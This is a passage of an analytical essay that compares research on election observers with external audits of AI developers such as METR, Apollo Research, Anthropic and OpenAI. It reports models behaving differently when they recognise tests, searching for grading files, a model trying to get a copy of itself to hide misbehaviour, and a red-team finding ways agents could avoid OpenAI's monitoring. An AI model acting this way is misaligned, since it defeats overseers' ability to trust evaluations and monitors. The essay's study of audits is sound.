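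A consultancy that also hoped to sell a developer other services would have even more to lose from a harsh report. American law restricts the other services that accountants can sell to companies they audit. Anthropic's requirement that evaluators not depend on it financially serves a similar purpose, but Anthropic decides which evaluators meet it. However, losing one developer would matter less to a large consultancy with thousands of clients than to a small specialist, which might not survive without access to the few companies it studies.

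### What would settle the matter

The best test would copy the Gujarat experiment. An independent body would assign auditors to developers at random and pay the auditors from a common fund, and researchers would compare their verdicts with those of auditors the developers chose. There are too few developers and qualified auditors for a large experiment, but each audit covers many separate claims, so the body could assign individual claims to auditors at random.

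Repeat audits would be easier to arrange. A second team that the developer had not chosen would receive the same records and write down its conclusions before reading the original report. One disagreement would prove little because audit methods are unsettled. But if the second teams were harsher in case after case, the most likely reason would be that developers had chosen the original auditors.

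Researchers could also compare METR's reports on its partners with its reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models, where it had no access to lose. If METR described similar problems more bluntly in the DeepSeek and Qwen reports, that would suggest it softens its language for its partners. The comparison would be imperfect because METR also had less information about those models.

Developers could help by disclosing which auditors they turned away and which individual evaluators they refused to approve. METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company assessment in late 2026, and it could help by publishing a list of every company that starts, so that none could drop out unnoticed.

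Apollo Research's public complaint about OpenAI's limits may provide an earlier test. If OpenAI gives Apollo a broader assignment in response, it will have rewarded a critic. If it replaces Apollo with a more agreeable auditor and gives no convincing reason, other evaluators will learn that complaining publicly can lose them work.

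## Does watching one place move the trouble to another?

Even an auditor who is free to be honest sees only part of a company. The second prediction was displacement, meaning that trouble would move to places, times or methods that auditors do not examine. Observers may instead deter people from cheating at all. Both effects make the watched place look cleaner, so researchers have to study unwatched places to tell them apart.

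### A natural experiment in Armenia

Hyde reports that none of the six elections Armenia held between independence in 1991 and the presidential election of 2003 counted as democratic. In 2003 President Robert Kocharian was running for re-election, and his side was responsible for most of the fraud. ODIHR's observers saw significant irregularities, including ballot-box stuffing, vote buying and people voting more than once, at more than a tenth of the polling stations they visited.

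ODIHR sent 233 observers to the first round. Its staff gave each team a list of polling stations picked arbitrarily from the complete national list. They wanted to cover the whole country without sending two teams to the same station, and they had no data on how each neighbourhood was likely to vote. The assignment was close enough to random for Hyde to treat it as a natural experiment.

Kocharian won an average of 54.2% of the vote at stations without observers, and about 6 percentage points less at stations that observers visited. Coverage ranged from about a quarter of the stations in one region to 70% in the capital, so part of the gap could have come from geography. But the gap was still 5.5 points after Hyde accounted for location.

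Kocharian needed more than half of the national vote to avoid a runoff, and officially he received 49.48%. Observers had visited 42% of the stations. Hyde (2007), in *The Observer Effect in International Politics*, multiplied that share by his average loss at visited stations and estimated that observers had reduced his national share by 2.44 points. Since he fell only 0.52 points short, they may well have forced the runoff, which he won. In the runoff, his share was still about 4 points lower at stations that observers had visited only in the first round than at stations they had never visited. Officials there may have expected the observers to return.

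The national estimate assumes that officials at unvisited stations cheated as much as they would have without observers, which Hyde's data cannot test. If observers lowered Kocharian's share by 3 points where they went, and his supporters added 3 points elsewhere to compensate, the gap between visited and unvisited stations would still be 6 points, but the national effect would be much smaller. Moving fraud at short notice would have been difficult, because the observers did not announce where they were going and each team visited many stations in a day.

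### Varying the share of stations observed

Researchers can separate deterrence from displacement by observing a larger share of stations in some districts than in others. Suppose a party plans to cheat at 20 of the 100 polling stations in each district, and observers stop all cheating at the stations they watch. The table shows how much fraud would remain at the unobserved stations in two cases, one where the party gives up the blocked fraud and one where it moves all of it elsewhere.

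| Stations observed | Fraud at unobserved stations if the party gives up | Fraud at unobserved stations if the party moves it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 of 70 (20%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |
| 50 | 10 of 50 (20%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| 80 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |

The observed stations are clean in every case, so comparing them with unobserved stations would always make the observers look effective. Only the last column shows fraud getting more common at unobserved stations as observers cover more of the district. If fraud at those stations became less common instead, that would suggest observers were deterring it even at stations they did not visit.

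The political scientists Joseph Asunka, Sarah Brierley, Miriam Golden, Eric Kramon and George Ofosu used this design in Ghana's 2012 election. According to Hanson's *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, they worked with a coalition of Ghanaian observer groups and controlled where 1,000 of its 4,000 observers went. They randomly assigned constituencies to have observers at 30%, 50% or 80% of polling stations, then chose the stations at random. The public learned which stations had observers only when the polls opened.

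The researchers also needed to measure fraud at stations without observers, so they checked whether a ballot box contained more ballots than the number of people known to have voted, and whether more people had voted than were registered. Observed stations were about 60% less likely to show signs of fraud. Some fraud moved elsewhere, but even in constituencies with many observers, cases of more votes than voters rose by only 13%, so observers reduced fraud overall.

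The average combines very different results from different places. In competitive constituencies, fraud fell even at stations without observers. In the strongholds of the two main parties, it moved to unobserved stations, an effect Hanson describes as very large. *Electoral fraud or violence* explains that a dominant party can use its local networks to relocate fraud. In competitive areas, party activists instead moved violence to unobserved stations, which takes less local organisation than moving fraud.

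### Inflating the voter register

An earlier experiment in Ghana found displacement during voter registration. Parties that plan to stuff ballot boxes have a reason to add false names to the register first, because otherwise turnout will look suspiciously high. In 2008 Ghana's electoral commission expected to register about 800,000 new voters and registered nearly 2 million. Some of the extra names belonged to people who had lost their voter cards and mistakenly registered again. The winner of that year's presidential runoff led by fewer than 50,000 votes.

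Ichino and Schündeln, in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, studied 39 constituencies during the 13-day registration period. They randomly chose 13 to receive observers, who visited about a quarter of the local electoral areas in each, also chosen at random. Within those 13 constituencies, the number of registered voters grew by about 3.5 percentage points less in observed areas than in unobserved ones. But each observed area raised growth in other areas within five kilometres by about 2.7 points. Party workers often drove supporters to registration centres, and when they found an observer at one centre, they seem to have driven some supporters to the next.

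Displacement cancelled only part of the benefit. Registration also seemed to grow more slowly across the constituencies that had observers, although the evidence for this was weaker. Ichino and Schündeln estimate that without observers, parties and voters would have added about 4,600 more names in those 13 constituencies. When they left out the effect of neighbouring areas, they found no reliable effect of observers, so a researcher who ignored displacement might have concluded that observers made no difference.

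### From ballot boxes to courts and the media

Incumbents can also change their methods, as Kocharian's government did after ODIHR condemned the 2003 election. The Wilson Quarterly's *Are election observers obsolete?* (2012) describes how the government encouraged biased media coverage and pressured state employees to campaign for it before the 2007 parliamentary election. Pro-government parties won, and the observers judged the election acceptable.

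The political scientists Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno examined 944 elections between 1990 and 2007. They found that high-quality monitoring was associated with later declines in the rule of law, administrative performance and media freedom. They argue that observers make election-day fraud riskier, so some regimes manipulate the contest earlier. This can do more lasting harm than stuffing ballot boxes, because a government that has taken control of the courts or the press also controls them between elections.

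This evidence is weaker than the Ghanaian experiments because nobody assigned observers to countries at random. A ruler who was already planning to weaken the courts might have been more likely to attract serious observers. *Improving Electoral Integrity with Information and Communications Technology* suggests that some cross-national studies may have had disappointing results partly because ordinary missions often visit a non-random set of polling places. Kelley's finding that elections with high-quality observers were better is compatible with Simpser and Donno's if voting became cleaner while the institutions around it deteriorated.

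Observers have changed their methods to some extent as fraud has moved. Before the 1986 Philippine election, they expected President Ferdinand Marcos to falsify the national totals. Hyde describes how observers recorded the counts at a random sample of polling stations and used them to estimate the national result, which helped show that Marcos had lost. In the early 1990s, missions began sending long-term observers months before the vote. But Hyde concludes that manipulation becomes harder to detect and prove as it moves away from the casting and counting of votes.

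Moving manipulation elsewhere can work even when everyone can see it. Before Ukraine's 2004 presidential election, the government cracked down on independent media, and someone poisoned the opposition candidate Viktor Yushchenko. According to The Wilson Quarterly, the United States and the European Union condemned the election only after evidence of falsified votes emerged. Opposition parties have reason to fear such leniency. Emily Beaulieu and Hyde found that a boycott is more likely when international observers are present, according to Good Authority, a political science site. Their explanation is that the opposition has the most to lose when observers approve a manipulated election.

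### What AI auditors do not see

Training runs have been an important gap in external audits. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes reviewing the decisions a developer makes during a run, as well as testing checkpoints and inspecting training data.

Such a review could reveal displacement that nobody intended. Suppose a model's written reasoning starts to mention cheating, and the developer responds by training it on examples of better-sounding reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but after many rounds the model may still cheat and no longer mention it. An auditor who saw only the finished model would find little wrong. Apollo therefore wants developers to record what they noticed during a training run and how they responded. It admits that nobody yet knows how much such correction is too much.

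Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in developers adopting them. But it also proposes ways to reduce the burden. Auditors could work during training, without delaying a release, and could practise on old runs whose secrets matter less. Old runs would be good for developing methods, though the public would learn little from them about a company's current models.

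Audits can also miss unreleased models that a company uses internally. If governments and customers ask only for audits of released models, a developer can avoid an audit by keeping a risky model for its own staff. Embedded evaluators can now examine some of these models, but at least one evaluator, Transluce, cannot publish results about them.

AI systems also keep changing after an audit ends. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recommends retesting a model when its developer changes it significantly, for instance by connecting it to new tools or training it further for a specialised field. New research by others can also make an existing model more capable. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that organisations such as Apollo and METR lack the time and access to test models rigorously even once.

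AI auditors have one advantage over election observers, who cannot watch what happened before they arrived. An auditor can read transcripts and training records from months earlier, as long as the developer kept them and agrees to share them. An audit that could cover any past period might deter misconduct between visits, much as the first round of observation in Armenia seems to have affected the second.

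Auditors have found gaps in developers' systems for monitoring their own AI agents. These gaps, like the problems behind the summer's incidents, may have existed before the audits, so they are not evidence that audits move trouble elsewhere.

There may be more displacement at AI companies than in Ghana, or less. An AI company resembles a party stronghold in that the same managers control the watched and unwatched work, and no rival is present to complain. Moving work can also be easy, since a team might avoid an audit just by classifying a training run as an experiment outside the agreed scope. But unlike a party, which gains from a false vote wherever it is cast, a developer does not gain from a model that deceives the company's own staff. Any displacement is therefore more likely to be accidental than planned.

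### Who picks the training runs

Auditors who cannot examine everything can still reduce displacement if they choose what to examine. In a hypothetical example, two of a developer's ten training runs have a serious flaw, and an auditor has time to examine three.

If the developer picks the three runs, it can choose them all from the eight sound ones, and the auditor will find no flaws. This could happen even if the developer doesn't know which runs are flawed. It might offer its best-documented runs because they are the easiest to explain, and careful teams may both keep good records and train well.

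If the auditor draws three runs at random, 56 of the 120 possible combinations contain only sound runs, so the chance of catching at least one flawed run is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. With five runs, the chance rises to about 78%.

These figures assume that an auditor always recognises a flaw. If the auditor had a 50% chance of recognising each one, the chance of finding at least one flaw in three random runs would fall to about 28%. A clean result from a small random sample is therefore weak evidence that all ten runs are sound. It is still better evidence than a clean result from runs the developer selected, which might be almost no evidence about the others.

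If staff know in advance which training run an auditor will examine, they can take special care with that one and neglect the rest. An auditor who chooses runs only after training has finished gives staff a reason to be careful with all of them. Reputable election observers keep their routes secret for a similar reason. Embedded evaluators will find secrecy harder, because asking the developer for access to a system reveals what they intend to examine.

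Random selection isn't always the best choice. OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which METR is due to assess, probably deserves attention more than a run picked at random. Auditors could always examine the largest runs and add a random sample of the others. For the sample to be informative, they would need a complete list of runs, and someone other than the developer would need to be able to verify its completeness.

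### Models that behave differently under test

People can steer an audit, deliberately or not, but an AI model can also mislead the auditor by behaving better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research calls the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. The model may deceive the developer as much as the auditor. The nearest equivalent in an election would be a local official who cheats without orders and hides it from both the ruler and the observers.

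Testers normally assume that a model's behaviour in a test indicates how it will behave in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) explains why this assumption may fail, and gives an early example from Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The model recognised that it was being tested and decided against misbehaving. Researchers found this out by reading its reasoning. The model did not seem to realise that anyone would read it, but a more capable model might.

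In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on research at Apollo, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. This is stronger evidence than a model mentioning a test, because it suggests that the awareness itself affects the behaviour. The talk puts the rate of awareness at 1–2% in Claude 3.7 and 20.6% in some experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for the files that would grade them.

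Later models have continued to reason about tests, as METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol do in 2026. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

Random selection makes it harder for a developer to steer an audit, but it will not help if every model in the sample recognises the tests. To deal with this evaluation awareness, auditors can make tests more realistic, read a model's reasoning, or study records of its ordinary work outside tests. IAPS warns that competition may push developers towards models whose reasoning people cannot read, which would rule out the second method. The developer holds the records of ordinary work, so an auditor who relies on them to catch a deceptive model again depends on what the developer chooses to share.

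### An experiment on developers

No experiment like those in Ghana appears to have been done with AI developers, so nobody yet knows whether audits move trouble around inside these companies. Researchers could test this within a single company by randomly varying the share of runs open to auditors across teams or months, then looking for changes in the runs that auditors did not examine.

Problems in unaudited runs would be hard to measure. In Ghana, researchers could use vote totals and registration figures from places no observer had visited. The closest equivalent in an AI company would be a fixed set of automated checks that the developer applied to every run, with the results going directly to an outside body. If audited runs improved and the others stayed the same, the audits would be deterring problems only where auditors looked. If the unaudited runs got worse as audits covered more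 of the company's work, the audits would be displacing problems into them.

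## Can an unfavourable finding be published and change anything?

A developer may block an auditor's unfavourable finding, or allow the conclusion to be published but withhold the evidence, so that outsiders have to take the auditor's word. Even if both are published, the developer may change nothing. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI generally let auditors publish unfavourable conclusions, but Anthropic withheld most of the evidence in the most important case. Both companies also changed some of their practices after audits, though it is seldom clear that an audit was the reason.

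### How a verdict helps citizens act

Hyde and Nikolay Marinov, another political scientist, explain in *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2014) how observers can hurt a ruler over whom they have no power. They start from the idea that the threat of mass protest helps keep elections honest. Citizens deciding whether to protest have two problems. Losing parties have reason to allege fraud whether or not it took place, so voters learn little from an allegation alone. Protest is also more dangerous in a small crowd than in a large one, so each person wants to know whether others will come.

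A made-up example shows how observers help with the first problem. Suppose incumbents win 100 elections, 30 of them by fraud, and the losers allege fraud every time. A citizen who hears an allegation can still put the chance of fraud only at 30%. If observers condemn 24 of the 30 stolen elections and, by mistake, 4 of the 70 honest ones, then 24 of their 28 condemnations are correct, and a citizen who hears one can be about 86% sure of fraud. Observers who approved all 100 elections would leave the chance at 30%. A public verdict also helps with the second problem, because people who hear it know that many others have heard it.

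Hyde and Marinov compared elections across countries and found that protest was more common after observers had criticised an election. Morrison and colleagues similarly found, in a study of rival observer groups, that there was far more unrest when both groups condemned an election. Neither result proves that the reports caused the protests, since blatant fraud would lead observers to criticise an election and voters to protest against it.

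Few people would protest in the streets over an AI audit. The people who could make a developer change its behaviour are mostly its customers, investors and staff, along with legislators, and some of them face a similar problem. An engineer who alone refuses to work on a risky model can expect the company to find someone else, and a developer that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. Outsiders also hear warnings from critics and assurances from companies so often that they learn little from either. A finding from an auditor whom both critics and companies trust could change what each of these people expects the others to do.

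### Venezuela's tally sheets

In Venezuela's presidential election of July 28, 2024, the opposition itself published most of the count. President Nicolás Maduro's government had kept the most popular opposition politician, María Corina Machado, off the ballot and withdrawn its invitation to European Union observers. The electoral authority declared that Maduro had won with about 51% of the vote, but never published results for individual polling stations.

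However, each of the country's roughly 30,000 voting machines had printed a tally sheet when voting ended, and the parties' witnesses had a right to copies. Opposition volunteers collected sheets from more than 80% of the machines, scanned them and put them online. Those sheets showed the opposition candidate, Edmundo González, with about 67% of the vote and Maduro with about 30%. The Carter Center, an American organisation that had observed the vote at the government's invitation, concluded that the election could not be considered democratic. The government could not suppress the evidence because thousands of people held parts of it before anyone knew the overall result.

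Maduro stayed in office anyway. People protested across the country, more than 20 of them died, and the authorities arrested about 2,000. The supreme court, which was loyal to Maduro, confirmed the official result, and González went into exile in Spain. Maduro began a new term in January 2025 and held power for another year, until American forces seized him. His vice president then took over.

Hyde and Marinov's mechanism worked up to the point of protest. Many citizens saw the evidence and protested, but the army and the courts did not abandon the ruler. A finding can therefore be public, well documented and widely believed without changing who is in charge.

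AI auditors have no equivalent of the election witnesses' copies. The records they examine stay on the developer's computers, and the auditors can publish only what the developer agrees to release. An outside body could hold sealed copies of certain records from the time the records are created, and open them if a dispute arose. The closest thing to such a body in the current agreements is the committee that will receive Transluce's complete findings, but it belongs to the board of OpenAI's own foundation.

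### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

METR's assessment of November 5 is the best test so far of what happens to an uncomfortable finding. METR concluded that AI was speeding up AI development, and it relied on evidence that Anthropic had the right to remove.

METR called its access to Anthropic's data "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The data covered pretraining (the first main stage of training), reinforcement learning and the computing power used in each area. Anthropic also shared its forecasts for a future model and its analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. METR saw the benchmark scores of unreleased models but did not run those models itself, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it had not asked to. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but the access exceeded METR's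 expectations.

The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models made it much harder to argue that the company had progressed at the usual pace apart from one sudden jump with its Mythos model. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could make that argument. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the rest.

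METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. After October 2025 the score rose about 1.9 times as fast as before. The table gives the range of METR's estimates, as Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report them.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment of most of the METR team | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
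| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval in the second row is too narrow because it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate moved almost as far as the third row allows, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the figure in the last row might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger.

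METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the increase came from AI. If the pace had doubled, the other factors would account for a rise of only about a fifth over the original pace.

All of this concerns well-specified tasks, where a grader can easily tell success from failure, and progress on open-ended work may be slower. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run, and the idea may turn out to be worthless.

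The estimate also bears on a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the result as roughly two rather than less than two.

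These figures help explain why METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, also at METR, went further, writing in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The estimates are too uncertain to reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2, so METR's more cautious wording seems right.

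### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted several kinds of evidence, which METR listed in general terms. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in method that get more from the same computing power), some key intermediate measures, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Competitors would want to see this material, and so would anyone trying to judge whether the acceleration will continue, because a serious bottleneck could stop it.

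The fourth prediction, that developers would cut damaging evidence, is hard to apply here because a finding that Anthropic is moving twice as fast alarms people who worry about safety but may please investors. However, METR was able to publish the figure of 1.97 and the doubts in Anthropic's private report, which counts against the prediction. Both made Anthropic's public wording look too reassuring. Anthropic could have removed them, and a company mainly trying to avoid embarrassment would probably have cut them first.

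Mowshowitz gives a less favourable reading, that METR was hinting the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. If he is right, readers saw only the weaker evidence, although METR's conclusions took all of it into account. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

That reliance makes METR's independence more important. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR also disclosed that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

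A company can also stop a check before it produces any findings to redact. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. This may be a more serious use of control than the redactions, because competitors would probably learn little from a rough division, and it would show whether a company's spending matched its statements about safety. METR could at least tell the public that the check had not gone ahead.

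A developer can also leave evidence out of its own reports. Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public material, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR states in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

The November finding spread despite the lack of evidence. The Associated Press ran a story on the day METR published it, carried in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The story's summary line gave the doubling without the range around it. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern in the field that AI might soon build more powerful AI autonomously, and that some people called for new regulation. A trusted auditor can evidently start a political debate by publishing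 only a conclusion, but people will need the evidence to settle it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's safety framework, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. White gave the House of Commons committee a similar answer on December 4. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy of the full report by December 11. Byrne accepted there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but not from a committee that would read it in confidence.

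Byrne's request helps to distinguish between two motives. A competitor would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless somebody leaked it. If Anthropic refused this request too, it would have to argue that the committee could not keep a secret, or admit to some other reason. Mowshowitz supports a tougher approach from the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would be a legal demand for the evidence, and no auditor's contract has so far given the public a way to make one.

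### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Another part of the fourth prediction was that developers would punish insiders who talk. By early October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with METR. According to NPR, one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

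The researchers later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise to admit embedded evaluators. When the company announced its four assessors in November, Korbak wrote that auditors needed employee-level access and that hiring them for a specific job would not be enough. Korbak called Altman's earlier pledge "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

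The researchers could have broken a confidentiality rule, as OpenAI alleges, and still be right about the pledge. Korbak's role makes the accusation harder for outsiders to judge, because a contact for investigators is supposed to give them information. Whether a given disclosure was misconduct depends on what OpenAI had authorised.

OpenAI has a fair interest in enforcing such rules, because companies would be more reluctant to let auditors in if employees could decide for themselves which secrets to hand over. But whatever the justification was, the dismissals will probably discourage other employees from telling auditors about problems, since OpenAI dismissed three of their colleagues after accusing them of telling an auditor too much.

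Levitsky and Way's account of selective punishment suggests judging the motive by whether OpenAI treats employees the same way when they leak confidential information that flatters the company. Outsiders cannot easily find this out, because nobody is likely to complain about such a leak. The case is therefore consistent with the prediction but does not confirm it.

A written list of subjects that any employee may discuss with an auditor would reduce the danger for both sides. OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo instead relies on a list of approved people. This protects the employees on the list, but the person who has noticed the problem may not be on it.

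### When developers changed something

Documents are the easiest thing for a developer to change. In May, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that automated AI research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted the claim itself, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to address some of these criticisms by revising the public report.

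The criticism may have had a lasting effect beyond the corrected report, which does not itself make a model safer. METR had also complained that Anthropic overlooked the danger of AI greatly accelerating research before it can do all the work alone, and had asked for earlier indicators of progress. By August, Anthropic's private report included such indicators, and the company let METR spend eleven weeks studying this danger, though it may have intended to do both anyway.

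OpenAI made a more practical change. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways an agent could have avoided monitoring as the system stood on July 21. When the tests began, OpenAI was monitoring none of its reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says the company now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

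This is the closest match between a published gap and a later repair. The summer's incidents had also given OpenAI strong reasons to watch its models more closely, so the audit may have influenced the details of the repair more than the decision to make it. OpenAI says it has fixed the other weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. A second round of attacks would be the obvious way to check, and OpenAI and METR have tentatively agreed to one.

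Better monitoring takes some of OpenAI's money and computing power, but it doesn't require the company to give up a model. Anthropic made a larger sacrifice. On November 30, 25 days after METR's assessment came out, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on making models more capable to safety projects. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) adds that Amodei may extend the delay if the company has not made enough progress on safety and security by January.

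Another measure is closer to METR's subject. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). The wait should give staff some time to find faults in a model before it helps build its successor.

The evidence that METR caused the delay is thin. Amodei said that no specific safety or security incident had prompted it, and he had already called for slower development in September, while METR was still at work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic was also facing growing criticism from people in AI safety who had once been its closest allies. METR's estimate probably added to the pressure, but Anthropic had enough other reasons to delay the release.

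It is also unclear how much the delay cost. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors may have liked the caution or expected rivals to slow down as well. Either way, the episode does not show what Anthropic would do if an auditor's finding threatened its revenue.

Anthropic's early-warning threshold could provide a better test, because a company that sets a threshold in advance has less freedom to decide later what a finding means. In the letter to the Commons committee, White broadly accepted METR's conclusions about acceleration but did not mention the threshold. If Anthropic announced that its models had crossed it, cited METR's review and tightened its safeguards as a result, outsiders could be much more confident that an auditor's finding had led to action.

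## Do controlled checks become independent over time?

Apollo Research and Transluce accepted narrow terms at OpenAI partly because they hoped to get wider ones later. Political scientists have argued for two decades over a similar question, whether a country that keeps holding unfair elections will eventually hold fair ones. Their studies suggest that repetition helps somewhat, but that a ruler who survives an election may hold power more securely for years. Outside pressure seems to matter at least as much as repetition.

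### What repeated elections changed in Africa

The political scientist Staffan Lindberg makes the most optimistic case. In *The Surprising Significance of African Elections* (2006), he argues that holding elections makes a country freer even when the elections are unfair.

Lindberg measured democracy using the civil-liberties scores that Freedom House, an American research organisation, gives each country every year, because the measure could not depend on elections. A score of 1 is the most free and 7 the least. The study covers 184 elections in 33 countries south of the Sahara that had held at least two elections in a row by June 2003. Lindberg compared the change in the score around each election (the year before and the year itself) with the change over the preceding years. Positive numbers in the table are average improvements.

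| Election | Change in the years before | Change around the election |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Second | −0.05 | 0.21 |
| Third | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Fourth and later | 0.00 | −0.10 |

Most of the improvement came with the first election. It should have come earlier if rulers had granted freedoms first and held elections afterwards. In Benin and Malawi, the score went from 7 to 3. Scores hardly fell back between elections, so governments were not just relaxing the rules for a campaign. The pattern held in 21 of the 33 countries, and six contradicted it. Guinea, for example, held regular elections from 1993 without becoming much freer, and its president later removed his own term limit.

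Lindberg offers several explanations. People who have voted begin to think of themselves as citizens with rights and expect politicians to respect those rights. Groups that observe elections or teach people to vote gain experience and remain active afterwards. Courts and police acquire a formal duty to protect political rights.

AI audits could build support in the same way. Evaluators gain experience, a company's staff get used to their questions, and outsiders come to expect access. When OpenAI announced its assessors in November, critics judged the programme against the employee-like access that Altman had pledged in September. As far as is known, no developer had offered that much access a year earlier.

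But the gains in Africa shrank with each election and disappeared by the fourth. Lindberg also left out five countries where war, a coup or a similar crisis had ended the series of elections, and their average score was a poor 5.4. Many of the first elections took place soon after the Cold War, when foreign donors were demanding reform. That pressure could have produced both the elections and the new freedoms.

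### Dangerous at first, reassuring later

Another political scientist, Jason Brownlee, doubts that contested elections bring rulers down. *Portents of Pluralism* (2009) followed 158 authoritarian regimes between 1975 and 2004. Competitive authoritarian regimes were no more likely to lose power than closed ones, but the two kinds differed in what replaced them. Brownlee estimated the chance that the fall of a typical regime built around one leader would lead to democracy.

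| Period | After a closed regime | After a competitive authoritarian regime |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1989 | 26.1% | 62.5% |
| 1990–2004 | 78.2% | 94.4% |

Competitive elections improved the odds of democracy in both periods, but for closed regimes the end of the Cold War improved them even more.

Brownlee's results may be compatible with Lindberg's. Brownlee also found that regimes with better civil-liberties scores in one year were more likely to fall in the next, so if elections raise those scores, they could weaken rulers indirectly. Causation could also run the other way, since a ruler who is losing control may grant more freedom.

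Knutsen, Nygård and Wig (2017), in *Autocratic Elections*, explain part of the disagreement by separating the period just after an election from the years that follow. They studied 259 regimes in 115 countries from 1946 to 2008. A shorter account, *You'd think dictators would avoid elections. Here's why they don't* (Wig, Nygård and Knutsen, 2017), reports that half of all regime collapses came in election years, although only 22% of all years were election years. A collapse was about 3.5 times as likely in an election year as in any other year (50/22 divided by 50/78).

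Their statistical model gives each election two effects that fade at different speeds. The danger to the regime halves every year, while the stabilising effect halves every eight years. In the simplest version, an election held *t* years ago changes the logarithm of the odds of collapse by

2.108 × 2^(−t) − 0.931 × 2^(−t/8)

The first term is larger at the start and the second soon overtakes it. Converting the result back into odds gives these figures:

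| Years since the election | Odds of collapse, compared with a similar regime that has held no election |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times as high |
| 1 | 1.2 times as high |
| 2 | 0.8 times as high |
| 5 | 0.6 times as high |
| 10 | 0.7 times as high |

The danger in the election year appeared in nearly every check. One check used the spread of elections in other countries to account for the possibility that unstable regimes are more likely to hold elections. The later stabilising effect was much less certain. Both effects were larger when more than one party could legally compete.

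A collapse did not always bring democracy. After Guatemala's March 1982 election, allegations of fraud led to protest and violence. Military officers removed the dictator later that month and took power themselves.

If audits work similarly, a developer is most exposed when a report comes out, because journalists, legislators and its own staff are all looking at the same finding. A developer that gets through that can cite the audit for years whenever somebody questions its safety, so a long series of mild audits could make a company harder to challenge. Auditors would also have more bargaining power just before they publish than in the months afterwards, so that is the time to ask for better terms.

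### When the opposition unites

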